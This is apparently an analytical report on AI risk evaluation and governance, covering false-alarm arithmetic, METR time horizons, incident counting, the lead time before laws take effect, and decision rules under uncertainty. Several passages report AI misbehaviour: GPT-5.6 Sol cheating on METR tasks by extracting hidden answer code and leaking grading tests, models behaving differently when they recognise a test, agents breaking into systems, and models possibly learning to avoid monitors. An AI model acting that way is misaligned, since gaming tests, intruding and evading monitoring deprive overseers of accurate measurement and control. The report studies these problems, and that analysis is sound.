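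This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but OpenAI still had to judge whether results on a browser and an operating system extended to "many" critical systems. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose most of the tests and decided whether the model had passed. AISI's December result is a useful outside check because Zero Energy resembles the second condition, in that the models had a goal and no instructions, but the result came three months after OpenAI's decision.

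The August statement is a precautionary alarm, which a company raises because it cannot show that a model is safe. Companies have also raised such alarms about biology. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think among the models released with extra protections, although their developers could not prove that the models were dangerous. Companies that raise precautionary alarms will miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms.

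### The arithmetic of false alarms and misses

Suppose 5% of models have a dangerous ability. A test flags 90% of the models that have it, but also 10% of those that don't. Of 1,000 models, 50 have the ability and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore 45 out of 140:

P(dangerous | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 32%

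About two-thirds of the alarms are false, even though the test correctly classifies 90% of the models that have the dangerous ability and 90% of those that don't. Only 5 of the 860 models that pass (0.6%) have the ability.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of those of the first. Suppose it is equally accurate and the developer runs it on the 140 flagged models. On average, it flags 40.5 of the 45 dangerous ones and 9.5 of the 95 others, so a model that fails both tests has an 81% probability of being dangerous. But the developer now misses about 9.5 of the original 50 dangerous models, compared with 5 before. If the developer instead runs both tests on every model and acts on either flag, it misses only 1% of the dangerous models (0.10 × 0.10), or half a model out of 50 on average, but it raises about 180 false alarms.

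It is hard to make two tests independent. Both might include puzzles whose solutions are on the internet, so a model could pass both tests from memory. If this caused half of the 95 false alarms, and the second test repeated all of those, only 44% of the models flagged by both tests would be dangerous.

The developer can also move the alarm level on a single test. The middle row of the table is the test described above, and the other rows assume that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

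| Alarm level | Dangerous models flagged, of 50 | Missed | False alarms, of 950 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 1 | 290 | 14% |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| High | 30 | 20 | 10 | About 75% |

Moving from the middle level to the low one catches four additional dangerous models and adds 195 false alarms. That is worth doing if a miss does more than about 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm means a month's delay and a miss could mean a catastrophe, many people would accept the trade. But developers and officials who see six false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all alarms, and the low level would then give no protection.

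The 5% base rate matters as much as the quality of the test. If half of all new models have the ability, the probability that a flagged model has it is 90%, and the probability that a passing model has it is 10%, compared with 0.6% at the 5% base rate. So a pass from the same test becomes less reassuring as an ability spreads.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much AI systems can do on their own. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation mostly times skilled people on software tasks and then has a model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

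p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which that chance is one half, and k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

To find h, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model passes almost all the long tasks, very different values of h fit the results about equally well. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). METR considers values of h above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. AISI has the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Only six of these take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

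Shorter time horizons are also hard to interpret. People's completion times vary a lot, and METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold, so an official who treats equal multiples as equal steps towards danger would be misled. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

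Evaluators can write longer tasks, but having people complete them for comparison is slow and expensive. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Their update for METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still have room to improve on such tasks, but people have to mark them, and markers can disagree.

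### When the result depends on the scoring

In June 2026, METR got three very different time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark them.

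| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR (2026) considers none of these figures robust. There is a reasonable argument for each rule. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it may well be able to, and leaving out the runs removes most of the evidence about long tasks. If a regulator had set an alarm at 40 hours, whether it sounded would have depended on the rule. For someone worried about loss of control, the cheating may matter more than the horizon, because a model that breaks into its own marking system is already doing something its operators forbade.

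METR concluded from the long-term trend and other test results that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be correct, but OpenAI supplied some of those results and had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions and advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

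Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good behaviour under test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Test skill and real-world help

A model can do well on written questions about a dangerous task without being much help to someone attempting it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a research agenda from more than 100 conference participants, notes that benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world. In biology, an amateur with good instructions may still contaminate the cells or misjudge what they see under a microscope.

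The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial that gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

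Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. The results are roughly consistent with AI lowering the success rate by up to 9 percentage points or raising it by up to 6, and a 6-point rise would almost double it. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though that too could be chance.

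The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about how much a model would help a trained biologist with one difficult step. A test that raised the alarm about the mid-2025 models could still have measured their knowledge accurately, even if that knowledge helped beginners less than the alarm implied.

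There is a similar gap in office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models manage far shorter tasks inside those companies than their test scores suggest, because real work is messy. Evaluators can reduce the gap by studying how people use models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes one such study, METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. These studies take months and need the company's cooperation, so they can't replace a test that has to be finished before a release.

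### What incident databases count

Incident records can reveal harms that no one thought to test for. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), recommends setting warning thresholds in advance for lawsuits, impersonations and cyberattacks as well as for demonstrations of dangerous abilities. To use such thresholds, officials need counts that are comparable from year to year.

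The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles from around the world and uses software to sort them and group them by event. An event counts as an incident if the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. It counts as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies on people to submit reports and on editors to review them.

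Incident records depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. A company that stops a dangerous action before it causes harm may tell nobody, and a victim of fraud may never learn that the caller's voice was synthetic. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of severity, because a fake photograph of a politician and a break-in at a hospital can each count as one incident.

The larger difficulty is that AI companies rarely publish how often people use their systems for a given kind of task, so researchers usually can't divide incidents by uses the way aviation authorities divide accidents by flights. Suppose a database lists 200 incidents one year and 400 the next. If people used AI three times as much in the second year, the number of incidents per use fell by a third. If journalists also became twice as likely to report an incident, the actual number of incidents stayed the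 same and the rate per use fell by two-thirds. If journalists instead became less likely to report incidents, the rate could have risen.

Researchers can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two databases, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 are in both. The second database contains 30% of the first one's incidents (60 out of 200). If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 150 / 0.30, or 500, of which 210 are in neither database. This assumes that the databases collect incidents independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap more than independent databases would, and the estimate will be too low.

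### Whether small incidents predict large ones

In 1931, the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent disasters by reducing small accidents. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of workplace injuries before an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people. The injury rate was a poor indicator of explosion risk because falls and cuts have different causes from an overfilled tower of flammable liquid.

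A small AI incident is a useful warning of a catastrophe if the two share causes. Thousands of chatbots inventing legal cases would be a nuisance for courts but weak evidence about an AI takeover. An agent that breaks into a system without authorisation, as several did in 2026, has completed a step found in many loss-of-control scenarios. The break-in doesn't show that the agent would then hide, copy itself or resist its operators, so a useful incident record would note how many of these steps occurred and what stopped the rest.

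A fall in incidents is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers can test their monitors by planting known violations in their logs. If monitors catch 45 out of 50 planted cases both before and after recorded incidents fall from 40 to 10, they haven't become worse at spotting that kind of violation. The test doesn't show whether they miss violations that are harder to spot than the planted ones.

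## The argument that risk grows faster than the capacity to respond

A capability test is useful only if people have time to act on its result. Many researchers and officials think that time is running short, because AI systems improve within months while governments often take years to respond. Their argument goes like this:

1. Some AI abilities that could contribute to catastrophic harm are growing quickly.
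2. Institutions rarely act without strong evidence of a danger, and that evidence tends to arrive late.
3. Institutions are not getting much faster at deciding what to do and then doing it.
4. So for a growing number of dangers, a response that waits for strong evidence will come too late.

People who accept this argument usually add that governments should act before the evidence is conclusive. That requires the further premise that acting early and being wrong would do less damage than acting late.

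### Where the argument comes from

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight AI models are an extreme case, because a developer can withhold a model before release but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that they could correct cheaply after a mistake, rather than try harder to predict the harm.

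His dilemma can arise slowly, as when a town becomes dependent on cars over fifty years. The "pacing problem", a term from technology law that Gary Marchant and colleagues used in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), is about speed. Marchant blamed rules that assume a technology will stay the same and institutions that have become slower at updating those rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule becoming outdated. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, so a model can become more capable without crossing the legal threshold.

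The first edition of that report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. It suggested that early warning systems could ease the dilemma. Some of these systems trigger specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears. Others make developers provide evidence of safety before they release a model, so officials don't have to wait for a warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took up the dilemma and treated evidence-gathering as one policy to pursue alongside others, such as encouraging insurance.

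The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found in its preliminary report of July 2026 that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. Models now get nearly perfect scores on many tests, developers decide most of what outsiders learn about their systems, and some models can recognise when someone is testing them. The panel warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is about missing knowledge and doesn't estimate how large the risk is. The panel judged the evidence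 dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

These reports are not independent of one another. Bengio chaired both editions of the safety report as well as co-chairing the UN panel, and the California report took the dilemma from the first edition. The panel also gives figures for the growth of AI capabilities but none for how long governments take to respond, so its figures cannot show that capabilities are growing faster than governments can respond. It says that more than 40 types of governance instrument exist and that people rarely measure how well they work.

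### Lead time and doubling time

Suppose evaluators track an ability that doubles every T months. They raise the alarm when it reaches level w, and it becomes dangerous at level d. After t months the ability has grown to w × 2^(t/T), and setting this equal to d gives the lead time:

lead time = T × log₂(d/w)

Here log₂(d/w) is the number of doublings between the alarm and the danger. A response works only if the lead time exceeds the response time.

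If the danger level is eight times the warning level, the danger is three doublings away. With a doubling time of seven months, the lead time is 21 months, and a response that takes 18 months is ready three months early. With a doubling time of four months, the lead time is only 12 months, and a response that still takes 18 months is six months late.

Officials could try to compensate by issuing warnings earlier. If an ability doubles every T months and becomes dangerous at level d, a response that takes R months requires a warning level below d / 2^(R/T). For an 18-month response, that is about one-sixth of the danger level when the ability doubles every seven months, and about 1/23 when it doubles every four.

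Suppose a model would be dangerous once it could complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. The warning would have to come when models could complete 27-hour tasks in the slower case and 7-hour tasks in the faster one. METR's January 2026 tasks could not reliably measure performance at 27 hours. Persuading a parliament to act at 7 hours would be much harder, because much could still change before models became dangerous. Fast growth therefore worsens the evidence dilemma by forcing people to decide on weaker evidence.

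Faster growth also reduces the time gained from more sensitive tests, but not the time gained from quicker decisions. Halving the warning level gives one extra doubling time, which is seven months in the slower case but only four in the faster one. Cutting a month from the response time gains a month in both cases.

The formula assumes that the doubling time is constant, that the ability grows smoothly, that someone knows the danger level, and that harm becomes possible as soon as the ability reaches it. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12, or 13.2 months if each takes 10% longer than the one before. Growth on AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, was far from smooth. If the true danger level is half the estimate, the lead time shrinks by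 one doubling time.

### How fast abilities are growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizons, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and got the same long-run rate. The LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* compares the old and new results for the period since 2023. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives a later figure for software, and AISI has made its own estimates for hacking tasks.

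| Ability and period | Source | Doubling time | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, since 2019 | METR | 196 days | 19 months |
| Software, since 2023, old tasks | *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* | 165 days | 16 months |
| Software, since 2023, new tasks | *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* | 131 days | 13 months |
| Software, since 2024, new tasks | METR | 89 days | 9 months |
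| Software, since October 2024 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 4.6 months | 14 months |
| Software, since late 2024 | Help Net Security | 4.2 months | 13 months |
| Hacking, as estimated in November 2025 | AISI | 8 months | 24 months |
| Hacking, since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 | AISI | 4.7 months | 14 months |

Most of the recent figures are between four and five months, which is good evidence that growth has sped up. The 89-day figure is an outlier and probably a little too short, since METR lowered its values for recent models by up to 20% in March 2026. The software rows are not independent, because they all use METR's measurements.

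The figures depend on the choice of tasks as well as on the models. The new tasks and testing set-up cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, so three doublings would take over three months less. A country deciding whether it has time to pass a law could reach a different conclusion depending on which version of the test it used.

AISI's revision shows how quickly a plan can go out of date. In November 2025, an official who expected three doublings between warning and danger would have counted on 24 months to prepare, enough for an 18-month response. By February 2026, the same calculation gave 14 months. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new trend.

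The faster rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. The post argues that progress will probably return to a slower pace once this training takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. A slowdown could leave enough time to respond, because an 18-month response fits within three doublings only if they average more than six months each. At METR's long-run rate of 196 days per doubling, the response would be ready with about a month to spare.

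### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Counting from the proposal is harsh, because the original text said little about general-purpose models. The response took 44 months if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

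The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, are taking longer. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The last of these rules will therefore apply more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

American states have been quicker. A California senator introduced SB 53, a bill on frontier AI, in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The process took 23 months if counted from the introduction of an earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators in New York introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

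The table shows how early a warning would have had to come for each law to be in force before the danger arrived.

| Law | Response time | Warning level needed, if the ability doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 12 months | 1/3 of the danger level | 1/8 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months | 1/9 | 1/45 |
| EU enforcement for general-purpose models, from ChatGPT | 44 months | 1/78 | 1/2,048 |
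| The same, from the Commission's proposal | 63 months | 1/512 | About 1/55,000 |

No test result could justify a law when a model is at 1/2,048 of the danger level. If the danger level were the ability to do a month-long task, that model could do only about five minutes of work. Legislators who move at the EU's speed therefore have to act on a general expectation about where AI is going, without waiting for measured evidence of danger.

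SB 53 passed quickly partly because it requires less. Bengio and colleagues describe its requirements as transparency about safety frameworks and incident reporting. A law that makes a company report an incident is easier to pass than one that makes it stop selling a product, but it may also prevent less harm. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to say how the new laws will affect risks.

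Governments can be slow in other ways too. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Noticing a change also takes time. METR says that because of its limited capacity, it may publish its measurement of a new model late or skip the model entirely. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the preliminary report, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.6 months, by then they will be about four and a half times their length at the time of the preliminary report. The panel also plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects.

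Future responses may be faster than past ones, however. The Commission needed years to get its powers over general-purpose models, but it doesn't need new powers each time a model raises concern, so its next response could take months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly says that most of the instruments governments need already exist, and that the open question is how to apply them. This is truer in the EU than in many other places. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

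### From ability to harm

A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. A person who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, laboratory skill and a willingness to kill, and a model with a longer time horizon supplies at most one of these. Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would make such an attack feasible. The factor of eight in the examples is an assumption too.

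This is a good objection to the claim that AI risk doubles every four months. It is a weaker objection to the lead-time calculation, which assumes only that a lack of ability is one of the main things preventing the harm. That assumption is more plausible for hacking, where an attacker needs little beyond software and a target, than for biological weapons.

Some critics also point out that other measures of AI progress don't double at all. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a fairly steady number of points each year, though the rate increased in 2024. It was 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 afterwards, according to figures that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reproduces.

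On this scale, the lead time is the gap between warning and danger, in points, divided by the points gained per year. A 15-point gap would have given 22 months at the old rate and gives 12 at the new one, so a response that takes 18 months would have been in time before but is too late now. The argument therefore holds even if growth is not exponential, as long as growth has sped up and institutions have not.

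### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against the pace argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and change how people work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the wider economic effects to take decades, which would give institutions much more time to respond than one would infer from test scores.

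A technology's abilities can grow much faster than its use and economic effects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recounts that electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors. The panel also cites Danish data showing almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages. In the United States, the share of firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in 2025–26, while an ability that doubled every four months would have quadrupled.

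ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and the panel says more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Many people can therefore try a new capability long before most firms have reorganised around it.

Slow adoption of AI may give more time to prepare for some harms than for others. People can gradually lose influence over their institutions no faster than those institutions hand decisions to AI, so slow adoption may add years to the lead time for that danger. It adds much less for harms that need only a few users, since a criminal group doesn't have to retrain a workforce or get approval from a procurement office. A system may also escape its developer's control before any customer has it, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests.

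Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that attackers also face practical problems, and that their targets use AI too. That is true, but slow adoption also delays defences. A public hospital that takes years to adopt a scheduling tool may take just as long to adopt AI-based defences, and attacks on it will continue in the meantime.

### Faster defence

Defenders can speed up too, at least in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With the help of advanced AI models, it fixed 423 in April 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. AI developers had given only selected organisations access to their most capable hacking models, so some defenders could look for flaws before most attackers had the same tools.

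If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, the danger need not grow. It depends on who is ahead. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month head start gives one side tools about 2.8 times as capable as the other's.

After finding a flaw, defenders still have to fix it and get the fix installed. Firefox usually updates itself, but a hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes, and replacing it takes money and time that AI doesn't provide. Publishing a fix can also show attackers what to look for on machines that haven't installed it. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. In biology, they cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

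Some responses are also much faster than legislation. AI companies paused training or withheld models within weeks of discovering problems in 2026, and the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models without passing a new law. If a response takes one month and the ability doubles every four months, a warning issued when the ability reaches 84% of the danger level still leaves enough time. Some companies and governments can therefore respond in time, but a company's pause doesn't bind its competitors, and a government can use emergency powers only where the law already provides them.

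### Using the time before a capability spreads

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling dangerous capabilities gets harder over time. The cost of reaching any given capability falls, so more developers can reach it, and eventually one may release it without restrictions. They therefore want societies to prepare for wide access to these capabilities by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and repairing the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks on a power grid, that might mean making it harder for criminals to get the best tools, fixing weak points in the grid's software, and keeping spare equipment and crews ready to restore power.

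Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a similar proposal in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". A new frontier result then serves as a warning to everyone else.

If harm requires wide availability, the buffer can be added to the lead time. Casper, of the Belfer Center pre-mortem, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months. With three doublings of four months each, the lead time becomes 12 + 6, or 18 months, which leaves no margin for the 18-month response. If nobody starts responding until a frontier model is already dangerous, only the six months are left, which is long enough to fix a browser but not to replace the computers in a country's hospitals. The buffer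 gives no protection if the system escapes from its developer or someone steals the model's weights.

Bengio and colleagues sort the preparations into four kinds: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Against a biological attack, companies can screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, health agencies can run networks that detect outbreaks early, governments can stockpile vaccines, and countries can strengthen international rules. These measures don't require knowing the danger level or predicting exactly when a model will reach it. Many would also help in a natural epidemic.

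There is still little evidence on how well these measures would work against harms from AI. They can also fail together. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were late because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. A hospital with excellent backups may also be disrupted if its suppliers and electricity company have none.

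Funding is uneven as well. AISI has offered up to £4 million in grants for projects that protect wider society, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience. This could narrow the gap, depending on how much goes to resilience and how soon.

### What survives of the argument

The evidence does not establish the broad claim that AI risk is growing exponentially and that institutions cannot keep up. Researchers have measured growth in certain AI abilities, not in risk, and some companies and officials have reacted within weeks.

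The argument is easier to defend when limited to harms that need only a few attackers or one uncontrolled system, and for which a lack of AI ability is one of the main obstacles. If legislators wait for strong evidence of such a danger before they start writing a law, the law will probably come too late at the growth rates of 2025 and 2026. This could stop being true if doubling times went back to six or seven months, or if the dangerous level of ability turned out to be much further away than people fear. The argument also doesn't show how likely the harm is.

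The natural remedy is to do the slow work before the warning comes, as aid agencies already do for food crises. They agree in advance which forecasts will trigger the release of cash or food, so they don't have to negotiate while a harvest is failing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports evidence from 12 countries that such early payments can improve families' diets and reduce the number who have to sell their belongings to eat. A legislature could likewise spend two years arguing over which test results should let a regulator halt a model's release, and the regulator could then act within weeks. The legislature would have to be ready to revise its threshold, because AI has no record comparable to the decades of droughts against which aid agencies can check their triggers.

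## The case for planning against unlikely, very large harms

Preparing years ahead costs money, and in most years nothing happens to justify the expense. People who want governments to prepare anyway usually argue that even a small chance of catastrophe is worth paying to reduce, because the damage could be so large. Insurers reason this way about fires and floods, but they have records of past losses to work from.

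### The expected-loss rule

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Preparation pays when the probability, multiplied by the loss that preparation would avert, exceeds its cost:

p × (loss if unprepared − loss if prepared) > cost of preparing

Suppose preparation costs 1 unit, and a catastrophe would cause 100 units of loss in an unprepared society and 40 in a prepared one. Preparation would then avert 60 units of loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. The same calculation applies to extinction, which is all or nothing, if preparation would prevent it in six out of ten cases.

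Published forecasts fall on both sides of that line. The table applies the rule to median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, its AIRO dashboard of AI forecasts in September 2026, and its earlier project with sceptics and worried specialists.

| Forecast | Probability | Expected loss, unprepared | Expected loss plus cost, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.12 | 1.05 |
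| Expert panel, more than 10% of people die, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.3 | 1.12 |
| Expert panel, same event by 2050 | 2% | 2 | 1.8 |
| AIRO, at least 10% of people die, by 2050 | 6% | 6 | 3.4 |
| Worried specialists, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 20 | 9 |

The table treats every event as equally harmful, although extinction would be far worse than the death of a tenth of humanity. It also assumes that a government pays once and stays prepared for the whole period. If it had to pay again every five years, it would pay about five times by 2050, and the break-even probability would rise to 5/60, or 8.3%, which is higher than either forecast for 2050. A stockpile that expires is therefore much harder to justify than a building code that lasts for decades.

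### When nobody trusts the probability

Doubt about a probability is not in itself a reason to do nothing. Suppose an official thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5.9%. If she is making a single decision by the expected-loss rule, she should use the average, 3%, and prepare.

High estimates strongly affect such an average. An official who has to choose between the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried specialists' 20% should prepare even if she thinks the specialists are probably wrong, as long as she gives them at least an 8% chance of being right. But anyone who persuades an official to give a very high estimate a little weight can therefore change her decision.

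Some officials will refuse to put weights on the experts at all, and decision theorists have rules for such cases. The best known is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result any choice could have achieved in the future that occurs. The planner finds the largest regret each choice could bring, then picks the choice for which it is smallest.

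| | Loss if catastrophe | Loss if none | Regret if catastrophe | Regret if none | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 41 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Don't prepare | 100 | 0 | 59 | 0 | 59 |

Minimax regret clearly favours preparing, and it needs no probability. Its serious weakness is that it gives the same answer whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a billion. If preparation cost c instead of 1, the largest regret would be c for preparing and 60 − c for not preparing, so the rule would favour preparing at any cost up to 30 units. The expected-loss rule would justify spending 30 units only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 50%. At the panel's 2%, the limit would be 1.2 units.

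Another rule, maximin, picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. Suppose preparation cost 30 and cut the loss from a catastrophe from 100 to 60. Maximin would favour preparing, because the worst outcome would be a total loss of 90 with preparation and 100 without. Minimax regret would favour not preparing, because preparation would waste 30 if no catastrophe happened, while failing to prepare would add only 10 to the loss if one did. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative.

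Climate researchers have used minimax regret on a real policy question. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 models from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them, and measured how much each policy would lose if a different model were true. The policy with the smallest maximum regret cut emissions faster. This was possible because climate scientists have many worked-out models to compare. AI researchers have far fewer, and the method covers only the possibilities someone has listed. Decision theory deals with "known unknowns" rather than "unknown unknowns", as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts it.

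### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a more practical approach, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts look for measures that do tolerably well across many futures, even if they are not the best in any one. They test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the policy to deal with those failures and test it again.

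Even if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much of the loss preparation would avert, a planner can calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for preparation to be worthwhile. A simple version of the calculation fits in a table, with a threshold probability for each share of the loss that preparation might avert.

| Loss averted, out of 100 | Break-even probability at a cost of 1 | At a net cost of 0.2 |
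|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |

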